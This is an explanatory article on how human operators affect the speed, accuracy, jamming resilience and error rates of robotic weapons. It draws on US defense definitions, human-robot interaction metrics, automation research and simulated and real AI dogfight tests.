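# Human operators in robotic weapons: whether they lower performance, and how designers work around them

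## What is being compared, and what counts as performing better

Robotic weapons are armed aircraft, vehicles, boats and munitions whose sensors and software do work that soldiers used to do on the spot. Most still depend on a person at some point in the attack, to fly the machine, approve its target or stop it. Makers and military users often say this person makes the weapon slower, easier to jam or less accurate than a fully autonomous version would be. The performance gap is the difference in results between a weapon with a human taking part in its attacks and the same or a similar weapon without one. Measuring it requires first deciding which human to remove and which results matter.

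The 2014 film *RoboCop*, José Padilha's remake of the 1987 film, dramatizes the claim that human operators lower the performance of robotic weapons and that designers work around them. A law bars robots that kill from American streets, and OmniCorp, which makes such robots, wants to sell them there. The company needs to "find a way to circumvent the law", Padilha said in Popular Science's *You Have Already Complied*. It builds what remains of a wounded policeman, Alex Murphy, into a robot body. In a test, Murphy shoots as accurately as the company's robots but slightly more slowly, so a scientist has software take over whenever Murphy's visor comes down for a fight. Murphy is then "just along for the ride", Padilha said in Den of Geek's *Jose Padilha interview*, and mistakes the computer's actions for his own decisions.

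Mind Matters' *Does a Lack of Empathy Make You More Efficient?* raises a fair objection that the company needed a man to use the loophole, but not a fast one. The film's robots are also flawed. *'RoboCop' hits the right messages*, from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, points to the opening, where a robot kills a child holding a kitchen knife. The film's writers decided how slow Murphy would be and whom the robot would shoot, so the film illustrates the claim but proves nothing about real weapons. The Campaign also notes that the film sometimes blurs remote-controlled drones with autonomous ones, and the phrase "human operator" can cause the same confusion.

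### Who the human operator is

The term "human operator" covers at least five different kinds of people. One is a crew member on board the weapon, like the pilot of a jet or the gunner of a tank. Many of the disadvantages of having a crew on board have nothing to do with the crew's judgment. After the United States lost an F-15E fighter over Iran in April 2026, rescuing its two-person crew took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel, according to Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande in *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute.

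Moving the pilot to a control station removes that burden and still leaves a person in charge of every attack. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, calls the result a remotely operated platform, meaning one under the active control of an operator who is not physically on it. But the platform then depends on a radio link. Bondar and Mande write that most of today's unmanned systems fall out of the sky or drift off course once jamming, terrain or distance cuts that link. The pilot also rarely works alone. For one first-person-view drone (a small attack drone that the pilot steers through its camera), Bondar and Mande count three to six people, including a pilot, someone who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack.

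An approver answers yes or no when software finds a candidate target, and does not fly the weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites a 2023 interview in which the head of Anduril, an American weapons company, said that its Altius drone identifies a potential target and the operator makes the final call to engage or abort. Yet Anduril has marketed the same drone as having an "operator on the loop". That phrase describes a supervisor, who watches a weapon that can carry out the whole mission by itself and steps in if something goes wrong. The two jobs may look identical, but the attack goes ahead if a supervisor does nothing, whereas it cannot happen without an approver's yes.

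Finally, a commander can set limits beforehand (an area, a period, a kind of target) and launch a weapon that nobody will steer or stop. The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, detects and destroys enemy radars in roughly this way. A person still decides to attack, but chooses a type of target rather than the particular radar that the drone hits. US policy accepts this kind of decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the required "human judgment over the use of force" does not mean manual control, and that people can exercise it when they decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

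Someone who says that "the human" limits a weapon's performance may mean that a crew is expensive and exposed to danger, that a radio link is fragile, or that a person takes time to give approval. A trial that compares an ordinary piloted drone with an autonomous one removes both the link and the approval, so nobody could tell from the score alone which of them had affected the result.

### The engagement sequence

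An attack follows a series of steps called the engagement sequence. Suppose the target is an armoured vehicle. A sensor picks up a shape (detect), and a person or program works out what it is (identify). A person or program then decides whether to attack it (decide) and releases the weapon (fire). The weapon is guided to the vehicle (guide to the target), and afterwards somebody checks whether it hit and what else it hit (assess). A one-way attack drone is launched before detection, so "fire" means committing it to its final dive.

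| Person | Where the person acts | If the enemy jams the radio link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crew on board | Every step, with whatever help the software gives | The crew loses outside orders and data but can still fight |
| Remote pilot | Every step, for as long as the picture lasts | The pilot usually loses the weapon, unless it can finish an attack already under way |
| Approver | Decide | New attacks stop, unless the designers let the weapon go on without approval |
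| Supervisor | Any step, but only to halt it | The supervisor loses the veto and the weapon can carry on |
| Commander who sets limits | Before the first step | Nothing changes |

Under the Department of Defense's definitions, software can take over most of this sequence and the weapon is still "semi-autonomous", as long as the operator decides which target to select. The software may acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the weapon over the last stretch (terminal guidance).

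Designers can close part of the performance gap by automating guidance while a person still chooses the target. The Switchblade 600, for example, is an American loitering munition, a drone that circles until it attacks and destroys itself in doing so. According to Just Security, operators flew earlier versions until the final dive, but those versions could pursue a selected target after losing the link to the operator. Jamming in the last seconds should therefore have little effect on such a weapon.

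Designers can go further and leave the operator less to decide. The Department requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, but it sets no minimum time for a selection and no minimum amount of information. This allows workarounds, which are designs or rules that satisfy a requirement for human control while reducing what the human decides.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual shorthand for these arrangements is the "loop". The glossary of Directive 3000.09 contains no loop terms, but the Congressional Research Service matches its categories to them, and the pairs are close enough to use:

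- **Human in the loop:** the weapon engages only targets that a person has selected or approved. The directive's category is the semi-autonomous weapon system, intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator".
- **Human on the loop:** the weapon selects and engages by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The directive's category is the operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, whose operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".
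- **Human out of the loop:** the weapon selects and engages with no person able or expected to intervene. The directive's category is the autonomous weapon system, which "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

Of the paired terms, "out of the loop" and "autonomous" match least closely. The Congressional Research Service equates them and contrasts them with supervised weapons, but the US Department of Defense's glossary counts supervised weapons as autonomous. Under the Department's definition, a weapon with a human "on the loop" is autonomous even if that person can veto its actions. The meaning of a claim that "autonomous" weapons did better or worse than others therefore depends on which group includes the supervised ones.

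The definitions also differ in whether they refer to capability or intent. An autonomous weapon system *can* select and engage targets, while a semi-autonomous one is *intended* to engage only targets an operator has selected. A drone that can operate either way could meet the first definition because of how it is built and the second because of how its users are ordered to operate it. Just Security describes the Altius in roughly this way, as a potentially autonomous weapon that its users reportedly run as a semi-autonomous one. Such a drone would be a good test of the performance gap, since it could fly the same mission in both modes.

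An operator in the loop may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, instead of picking out every object the weapon strikes. A model of tank is too broad to count as such a group. Some homing missiles lock on only after launch, but the Department still classes them as semi-autonomous. It relies on tactics and procedures to make it likely that the seeker will find only targets the operator selected.

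The directive's 2012 edition, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, had "human operator" where the 2023 edition has "operator". The newer glossary defines an operator as a person, so deleting "human" does not by itself remove the person. Among its other objections, Human Rights Watch (2023) said that the new edition left key terms ambiguous. Every covered weapon must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment", but that standard has no agreed definition. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 has since ordered an update of the directive. Military writers also use "in the loop" inconsistently. US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 describes a human-in-the-loop system as one "in which a human initiates actions", according to Bloomberg reporters in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Under that wording, a person who starts a search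 could count as in the loop without having selected a target.

Bondar and Mande argue that the definition of the weapon should cover both the drones and the software that merges sensor feeds and assigns targets to many of them, because that software can itself select and engage targets. If they are right, counting the people at a drone's controls can be misleading, because a pilot may steer by hand all the way to a target that a program picked.

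The other side of the comparison, a weapon with the human truly out of the loop, is hard to find. Harpy arguably qualifies, but it hunts radars, which reveal themselves by their emissions. Ukrainian intelligence has called Russia's V2U drone autonomous, and the drone can reportedly select and engage targets with no operator. Bondar and Mande say in one place that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, though Russia is the closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Some analysts concluded from a 2021 United Nations report that the Turkish Kargu-2 had attacked autonomously in Libya, but its maker, STM, disputes this. Many statements about the performance gap therefore compare an existing weapon with one that somebody expects to build.

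### The measures

Even with the two weapons settled, "better" can mean at least seven things.

- **Speed:** the time from detection to impact, or only the time the decision takes. A ten-second approval hardly matters on a twenty-minute flight. Against an incoming missile it may be all the time there is.
- **Hits:** the share of attacks that strike the intended target.
- **Survival under jamming:** the share of missions that the weapon can complete after the link fails.
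- **Cost:** the money, equipment and own casualties spent for each result.
- **Weapons per person:** at one end, the three to six people behind a single first-person-view drone; at the other, Anduril's promise of whole teams of drones under one operator.
- **Wrong engagements:** attacks on people or objects that nobody should have attacked. The Department's nearest term, "unintended engagement", covers force against targets that commanders or operators did not intend, so it may miss an attack that someone ordered deliberately and mistakenly.
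- **Lawfulness:** whether the attack complies with the law of war. This works as a threshold more than a score, because no amount of speed makes up for an unlawful attack.

Wrong engagements alone cannot measure a weapon's performance, because a weapon that never fires has none. Directive 3000.09 calls for an acceptable level of risk while the weapon still meets its mission, and rules out "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". It leaves others to decide what level is acceptable. A human operator also may not always make a weapon slower or its use more careful. In a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government said that automated targeting functions can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. That claim is about what the technology can do, and it needs evidence as much as the claim that human operators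 are slow.

Just Security describes a case in which a weapon could do better on one measure and worse on another. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Suppose one version of the swarm then hunts for individual tanks in the area, while another must request new approval. The first will probably destroy more tanks, especially if the enemy is jamming communications. It is also more likely to hit a vehicle that was never part of the formation. If it breaks the law of war in doing so, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

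Budgets may soon depend on which of these results testers record. In an October 2026 letter about the Pentagon's drive to adopt autonomous weapons faster, quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, Owen West and Max Strasiser wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut." A competition with heavy jamming and no civilians on the range would favour the swarm that hunts on its own, but the other swarm might win if the test placed civilian trucks among the tanks and counted every truck destroyed.

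## Theory: how a person changes speed, workload and error

The operator of a robotic weapon may answer slowly, be busy with another drone, lose the radio link or turn down a good target. The effect of each is calculated differently, as is the burden of carrying a crew on board. The worked examples use round, illustrative numbers that do not describe any real weapon.

### The time budget

The time a defender has to respond is the distance at which sensors detect a threat divided by the speed at which it closes. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 24 km away. The missile arrives in 80 seconds if it flies at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, and in 27 seconds if it flies at 900. An officer who needs 15 seconds to judge each threat needs 60 seconds to judge four missiles arriving together. That leaves 20 seconds to spare if the missiles are the slower kind, but the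 faster ones hit while the officer is still judging the second.

The crew actually has less time than this, because the defending missile has to fly out and meet the threat. In *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*, a 1993 article on American naval defences, Ousborne explains that if a ship detects a missile late, takes long to react and fires a slow interceptor, it destroys the missile so close by that the debris may still hit the ship. If the interceptor flies at 600 metres per second and must meet the threat at least 3 km out, its flight takes 5 seconds, so the crew has to launch within 65 seconds against the slower missile and within about 18 against the faster one.

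Real missiles move at roughly these speeds. According to War on the Rocks' *Red Sky in Morning*, the subsonic Exocets fired at the American frigate Stark took almost two minutes to cross 20 nautical miles, and a Russian Kalibr would take 45 seconds. RANE's *United States The Supersonic Anti Ship Missile Threat* (2008) describes a late Soviet design whose last stage flies about 20 feet above the sea and covers the final 10 miles in just over 20 seconds. Flying that low also hides a missile behind the horizon for longer, according to TWZ's *Navy Blasts Supersonic Sea Skimming Target With SM-2 Missiles In Impressive Video*, so the defender detects it at closer range and has less time to respond.

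A delay matters more when the missile is faster or comes into view at closer range. In a textbook example from Boord and Hoffman, in *Missile Defense Problem*, a missile at the speed of sound comes into view 56 km away and travels 3.43 km, about 6% of the distance, during a ten-second reaction time. In the same ten seconds, the 900-metre-per-second missile would cover 9 of its 24 km. Sensors, computers and launchers account for part of the reaction time, so attributing all of it to the operator would overstate the performance gap.

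One way to reduce time pressure is for people to make decisions before a missile appears. Ousborne wanted crews to manage their defences through rules they had set in advance, instead of reacting to each threat as it came. Aegis, the US Navy's main air-defence system, already allows this. *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (Davidovic, 2022) reports that Aegis can engage more than 100 targets at once and has four levels of autonomy, and that the commander picks a level for each kind of threat the ship might meet.

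An officer could also approve a defence against all four missiles at once. That takes 15 seconds instead of 60, which just fits within the 18 seconds available against the faster missiles. But the officer then checks the group rather than each object in it, and could miss an airliner that separate checks might have caught. Ousborne notes that ships near a coast face heavy commercial air traffic and that operators struggle to tell hostile, neutral and friendly contacts apart.

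The argument that a human would take too long to decide is strongest for defences against incoming missiles and mortar shells. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, accept that some defensive weapons already work without a human decision because these threats can arrive too fast for one. They add that such weapons fire at inanimate targets, within tight limits and in fairly orderly surroundings. A drone attack on a parked vehicle leaves much more time for a human to decide.

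### How many weapons one person can handle

Anduril's promise of whole teams of drones under one operator depends on how much attention each drone needs. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, turned this into a formula. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while its operator ignores it. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to set it right. One robot takes up a share of the operator's attention equal to interaction time divided by the sum of the two, and the number of robots that one person can run (the "fan-out") is the inverse of that share:

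fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a hypothetical drone can fly unattended for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of help, one operator can handle five of them (60 ÷ 15 + 1). While one drone flies unattended, the operator spends 15 seconds on each of the other four and returns to the first just as it needs help again.

This schedule keeps the operator busy for all 75 seconds of every cycle. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Three of these drones would keep the operator busy 60% of the time and four would take 80%, so by that standard the sensible limit is three.

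Drones also don't ask for help in neat turns. Two may need it at once, so that one has to queue, or the operator may not notice that a drone is in trouble. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the bottom of the fraction:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the illustrative drones wait 15 seconds on average, the limit falls from five to three, because 60 ÷ 30 + 1 = 3. Time the operator spends thinking while a drone waits counts as interaction. Cummings and Mitchell treat the result as an upper limit, not a forecast of how many drones someone will manage.

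The researchers tested the correction for waiting time on 12 people, most of them cadets or serving officers and none with operational drone experience. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Some had only a table of times, while others had a graphical timeline, a timeline with recommendations, or software that armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Operators' failure to notice that a drone needed attention caused 63% of the waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including waiting time reduced the predicted capacity by between 36% and 67%.

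The 36% drop came from the version with the veto. Operators who had the least to do still missed things. Operators struggled most with the version that recommended schedule changes, because they became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, but the result suggests that more software doesn't always free the operator. The veto would be useless in the missile example above, where the faster missile's whole flight lasts 27 seconds.

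The formula can also make a design look better than it is. Olsen and Goodrich point out that engineers can lengthen neglect time by making a robot slower, which may do nothing for the mission. An operator who distrusts a robot will step in early, which shortens neglect time. More robots also mean more to remember, so each interaction takes longer, and sending a third robot after two targets gains nothing. Crandall (2009) calls neglect time and interaction time valuable but says they don't provide enough information on their own.

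Even so, the formula helps to distinguish piloting a drone from approving its attacks. A drone that someone steers continuously has a neglect time close to zero, so that person can fly only one. If each drone flies itself and needs a 15-second approval every ten minutes, the uncorrected limit is 600 ÷ 15 + 1, or 41 drones. A force that wants many weapons per person therefore gets most of the increase by automating the flying, and could still have a person approve every attack. But if all 41 drones find a target at once, the last request waits ten minutes, and the target may be gone by then.

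For a weapon that needs no attention in flight, interaction time is zero and the formula sets no limit on how many weapons one person can operate. However, Olsen and Goodrich count reprogramming as a kind of interaction, and they observe that some robots run independently for only a small fraction of the time that people spend on them. An accurate count of weapons per person would include whoever updates the software between missions.

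### The radio link

For a drone, a broken link is much like an operator who has looked away. Olsen and Goodrich make this comparison, noting that engineers who had to cope with long communication delays built robots that tolerate neglect.

Suppose a remote pilot hits the target on 80% of missions when the link holds, and the link holds on half of them. The pilot then hits on 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, of all missions. An autonomous drone that needs no link and hits on 60% of missions does better, even though it is less accurate than a pilot with a working link. The pilot does better once the link holds on more than 75% of missions, because 0.8 × 0.75 is 0.6. An autonomous drone could therefore do better than a piloted one on a heavily jammed stretch of front and worse a few kilometres away, with the same pilots and software. Battlefield reports from Ukraine give some evidence of how often links fail.

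Terminal guidance is a compromise in which the pilot chooses the target and software finishes the attack if the link fails. Suppose that four out of five link failures come after the pilot has chosen, and that the software then hits 60% of the time. Out of 100 missions, 50 keep the link and produce 40 hits. In another 40 the link fails late, and the software adds 24 hits. The last ten missions fail. The total is 64 hits, slightly more than the fully autonomous weapon scores, and a person chose the target for every hit. With these numbers, terminal guidance beats full autonomy whenever more than two-thirds of the failures come after the choice, so it does worse if jamming usually starts before the pilot has found a target.

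Davidovic describes the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, an American weapon that can continue to its target if it loses contact with its commanders in the last moments. She also describes Collaborative Operations in Denied Environments (CODE), a US programme for groups of drones that rely more on their own software as jamming gets worse. How much the person decides in such a system can therefore change during a flight, and a test without jamming would not show how the weapon behaves when jammed.

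The calculation has two weak points. It assumes that jamming is random, but an enemy would probably jam hardest around the most valuable targets, which would put the remote pilot at a greater disadvantage. It also counts only hits, so it treats all failures alike. A piloted drone that loses its link usually crashes or drifts away. An autonomous weapon that misses its target on 40 missions out of 100 may do the same on those missions, or it may hit something else.

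Even a working link adds delay. Altmann and Sauer expect communication delays of up to a few seconds, and they think an autonomous weapon would gain a clear tactical advantage over a remotely controlled one by avoiding them. A truck driving at 15 metres per second moves 15 metres during a one-second delay. That matters to a pilot steering by hand in the final dive, but very little to someone whose only job was to approve the truck as a target a minute earlier.

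### Approval as a filter

An approver affects accuracy as well as speed. Suppose a weapon's software examines 1,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. It correctly flags 90 of the targets and wrongly flags 45 other objects. If the weapon attacks everything the software flags and never misses, it hits 90 real targets and 45 objects that are not targets.

Now suppose that a reviewer checks each flag and approves 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the false ones. Hits fall from 90 to 81, and wrong engagements fall from 45 to an average of 13.5. A maker who counts only hits would see a 10% loss and miss the 70% reduction in wrong engagements.

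| Arrangement (illustrative) | Hits | Wrong engagements | Share of attacks on real targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reviewer | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| Reviewer approves 90% of correct flags and 30% of false ones | 81 | 13.5 | 86% |
| Reviewer approves 99% of correct flags and 95% of false ones | 89.1 | 42.75 | 68% |

A reviewer who can only approve or reject the software's suggestions cannot recover the ten targets it missed, so the best possible score is the 90 hits the weapon would have made without a reviewer. A test that counts only hits will therefore make any reviewer, however good, look useless or harmful.

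The result changes if weapons are scarce. Suppose the force has 60 munitions for the 135 flagged objects and attacks them in no particular order. Without a reviewer, 40 munitions hit real targets and 20 hit something else. With the careful reviewer, about 51 hit real targets and 9 do not. The reviewer raises the number of hits because each false flag that gets approved uses up a munition. So whether approval lowers performance depends partly on whether the user is short of targets or weapons.

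It also depends on how rare the targets are. If only 10 of the 1,000 objects were real targets and the software's error rates stayed the same, it would flag 9 of them and about 50 other things. Without human review, the weapon would make more than five wrong engagements for every correct one. Software that does well against a column of tanks in a desert could do this badly in a town, where targets are rarer.

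The last row of the table shows a reviewer who approves almost everything and prevents about two of 45 wrong engagements. At 15 seconds per decision, checking all 135 flags still takes nearly 34 minutes, so the force has most of the delay of human control and almost none of the protection. One cause is automation bias, a tendency, measured in experiments, to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough.

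Design can also make operators less likely to reject a weapon's judgment. Davidovic explains that developers test a weapon together with its operators, and often change the display or the training when weapon and operator together make too many mistakes. She imagines a weapon that correctly identifies a target next to something that looks like a school bus, but the testers keep rejecting the identification. The developers remove the confusing detail from the display, and the testers correctly start to agree with the software. This improves the results, but it also leaves operators with less information that could lead them to object.

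In the table's terms, the developers meant to raise approval of correct flags from 90% towards 99%. They may also have raised approval of false flags, which a test using only real targets would not reveal. To tell a better interface from a workaround, testers would have to include some false flags and report both approval rates.

Davidovic concludes more broadly that whether a person makes a weapon safer is a question of fact, and that if a weapon works better without one, safety is a poor reason for keeping the person. That seems right, provided that "better" takes wrong engagements into account. In the example, removing the careful reviewer gains 9 hits but adds 31.5 wrong engagements, which few people would call safer.

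### The body on board

A crew on board also brings physical limits. Altmann and Sauer expected future autonomous aircraft to make turns that no human pilot could endure. The radius of a turn is the square of the speed divided by the sideways acceleration. Suppose an aircraft flies at 250 metres per second and its pilot can withstand nine times the force of gravity. Its tightest turn has a radius of about 710 metres. If nobody is inside and the airframe can withstand fifteen times the force of gravity, the radius shrinks to about 425 metres.

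The crew also needs air, pressure, seats and a way to escape, and the weight of this equipment reduces how much fuel or weaponry the aircraft can carry. People tire on long flights, and they have to come home. An aircraft with fuel for 1,000 km can attack a target 500 km away and return, or one 1,000 km away if it doesn't have to return. Removing the crew provides this extra range only when the owner is willing to lose the aircraft, since an expensive drone has to return as well.

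None of this favours autonomy over remote control, because a pilot on the ground feels no acceleration, can hand over to a colleague after a few hours and is safe whatever happens to the aircraft. But a remote pilot in a close air fight has to deal with link delay, and an aircraft can travel 250 metres in one second.

Altmann and Sauer thought that shorter reaction times would matter more than tighter turns, and expected autonomous aircraft to have a decisive edge over both piloted and remotely controlled ones. They may be right about the flying, but a person could still choose which aircraft to fight and leave the manoeuvring to the machine, as with terminal guidance.

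### Bainbridge and the leftover job

So far we have treated the operator's speed and error rate as fixed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that both depend on the job the designer leaves the operator to do. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, not weapons. She observed that designers who regard operators as unreliable and inefficient try to get rid of them. But designers make mistakes too, and they leave operators the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. These can be an arbitrary collection, with little support for any of them.

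Automation usually leaves the operator two jobs, watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong. Bainbridge cites research which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Taking over is harder still. Skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent months watching a machine may no longer be an expert. The operator also needs a feel for what is going on. In some plants, operators who controlled the process by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it. An operator who has to take over at once has no time to do this, and the situation is already abnormal.

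Engineers install a computer because it decides better and faster than the operator, then ask the operator to check its decisions, which Bainbridge called an "impossible task". Nobody can check them in real time, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgment was not good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see how it could be good enough to judge the results.

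A supervisor on the loop of an autonomous weapon has much the same job. The argument partly supports the makers, because a supervisor who cannot keep watch or take over in time adds cost but little benefit. Bainbridge also concedes that supervision can directly lower performance. If people must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a pace that they can follow, which may not be the most efficient. She also reports a study in which the system did worse with computer help because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

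But the argument also undermines any conclusion about human nature drawn from testing people in a badly designed job. An operator who misses a rare error after two quiet hours might have caught it while actively controlling the weapon. Bainbridge's remedies were regular hands-on practice, simulator training, alarms, and displays that show what the machine is doing. She thought that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, might need the greatest investment in training, so an army that automates its weapons to save on training would be going against her advice.

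Bainbridge accepted that only a reliable automatic response can handle failures that unfold within a few seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. The same reasoning applies to weapons. If a weapon is too fast for anyone to supervise and too unreliable to leave alone, a supervisor won't make it safe. Bainbridge also expected some people to stay in automated systems for reasons unrelated to efficiency, including that "the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component." A designer can meet that demand by having a person present, which is much easier than giving the person a job they can do.

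### When delay is useful

The speed calculations all count the time a person spends thinking as time lost. That is reasonable if the threat is real and the order to attack is right, but otherwise the delay may be the only chance to discover the mistake.

In the best-known case, in 1983, the Soviet early-warning system falsely showed an incoming American nuclear attack, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction to his superiors instead of an attack (Horowitz, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*). The system did not use machine learning, but Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine over his own judgment. Altmann and Sauer write that both the United States and the Soviet Union received false warnings of nuclear attack on several occasions, which people checked and found to be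 mistaken each time. The causes ranged from sunlight reflected off clouds to training tapes loaded by accident.

They had time to check because ballistic missiles take 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers take hours. Altmann and Sauer worry about what could happen without that time if two hostile swarms were close together in a crisis. In their scenario, one swarm's software misclassifies a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame and counter-attacks within a split second, and the other swarm responds before anyone on either side knows what has happened. They compare this with the stock-market "flash crash" of May 2010, in which high-speed trading programs played an essential part. Automatic circuit breakers stopped that fall by suspending trading, but they relied on the exchange's authority to halt everyone at once, and no one has that authority over two opposing armies.

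The comparison with Petrov is limited because he had minutes to decide and doubted the screen. A 15-second approval gives an operator little time for doubt, and an operator who approves 95% of false flags isn't using even that time. Delay is also more dangerous in some situations than in others. If a ship holds its fire against a real missile, its crew may die, whereas shooting down a decoy wastes an interceptor and probably doesn't start a war. A force attacking another country's soldiers can usually wait, and it cannot undo the attack. The case for removing the person is therefore strongest for weapons that stop incoming munitions and much weaker for weapons that begin an attack.

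Time also allows people to call off an attack. Suppose a drone is 12 minutes into a 20-minute flight when headquarters learns that civilians have moved into the target building. A pilot with a working link can turn it back. A drone flying in radio silence to avoid jamming would carry on, and a scorer who counts strikes on the assigned target would record a success. Computer Weekly's *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war?* similarly argues that the risk of casualties, differences of opinion and chains of command slow governments' use of force, at least enough for people to consider alternatives.

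Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* notes that autonomous weapons could attack their own side much too fast for people to keep up, which gives armed forces their own incentive to keep a person in the chain of decisions as a fail-safe. But an opponent may not show the same restraint. In 2016 Bob Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said the United States would not delegate lethal authority to a machine, and would delegate authority only for things that happen faster than human reactions, such as cyber or electronic warfare. According to Altmann and Sauer, he conceded that a competitor more willing to delegate might force the United States to reconsider.

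Horowitz is less sure that this is inevitable. He writes that researchers have too little evidence to test the claim that artificial intelligence makes nuclear war more likely, and that leaders who understand the risks may become more cautious about what they automate. He expects the choice to automate to depend largely on whether a country trusts its ability to retaliate after a nuclear strike. A government with that trust has less need to hurry and can more easily keep people in the decision, while one that fears losing its weapons in the first minutes has a reason to automate. A false alarm would also be most dangerous for a government with that fear.

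## Controlled experiments: people, machines and the two together

The calculations above used invented reaction times, approval rates and link delays. Researchers have measured a few of the real values, mostly without weapons. They have matched software against fighter pilots and champion drone racers, and tested when people follow a machine's advice. The best-known contests test flying, which is a different skill from deciding what to attack.

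### Simulated dogfights

In August 2020 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams had written software to fly a simulated F-16 fighter in close combat. The winning program, from the small contractor Heron Systems, then fought an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, who used a virtual-reality headset and joystick. Heron's program won all five rounds and Banger never fired a shot, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*.

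*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) explains what counted as a "shot" and how fights were decided. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a two-degree-wide cone extending from the attacker's nose. The damage per second was (3,000 − distance in feet) ÷ 2,500, so it fell from 1 at 500 feet to 0.5 at 1,750 feet and 0 at 3,000 feet. A pilot lost by taking too much damage or by dropping below 1,000 feet. If neither had lost after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

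The simulator gave the software the opponent's position, speed, orientation and remaining health, with no sensor noise. A pilot in a real dogfight has to look for the other aircraft and can lose sight of it, which could never happen to this software. According to Fortune (2020), Heron's program aimed more accurately than Banger. Its exact knowledge of his position may explain this.

Pope and colleagues built Lockheed Martin's entry, which came second and also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 instructor course 5–0. So the result didn't depend on one team's program. But both programs flew in the same simulator and could have exploited any flaw in it. Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme at DARPA, worried that Heron's program might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact", as quoted in The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020).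 The programs also hadn't learned the safety rules that fighter pilots train under, including those that keep pilots from breaking the jet, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). Banger may have flown more cautiously out of habit.

DARPA officials claimed only that software could credibly manoeuvre and aim in a simple one-on-one fight, according to Breaking Defense (2020). That limited claim seems right. The only other aircraft was always the enemy, so the software did not have to identify a target and could not attack the wrong aircraft.

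### The same fight in real aircraft

DARPA and the Air Force then moved the contest into the air with the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. In the first 12 flights, in December 2022, the software fought only simulated opponents, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. Over two weeks in September 2023, it flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. The aircraft began with defensive manoeuvres and went on to head-on passes, coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to Edwards Air Force Base. Two pilots sat in the X-62A in case something went wrong but never had to take over.

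Officials said the software "performed well" but wouldn't say how many times it won, citing "national security reasons" (Defense One, *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight*, 2024). They also said that simulated and real flights still differed. Without the score, these flights can't show whether software fights better or worse than a pilot.

The score might not be very informative anyway, because some fights started with the X-62A at a disadvantage and the crew switched between versions of the software in flight. The ratio of wins would therefore depend on which set-ups and versions the testers chose. Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme for DARPA, said that the purpose was to show that such tests could be safe. The tests could achieve that even if the software lost every fight.

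The closest thing to a published result came later in 2024, when Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A. He called the software's contest with a pilot who had 2,000 to 3,000 hours of experience "roughly an even fight", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The crew had tried three versions of the software in 10 to 12 situations. In Federal News Network's *AI and human pilots were 'roughly even' during latest tests*, Kendall also predicted that the software would beat a less experienced pilot and said the technology was "not quite ready yet".

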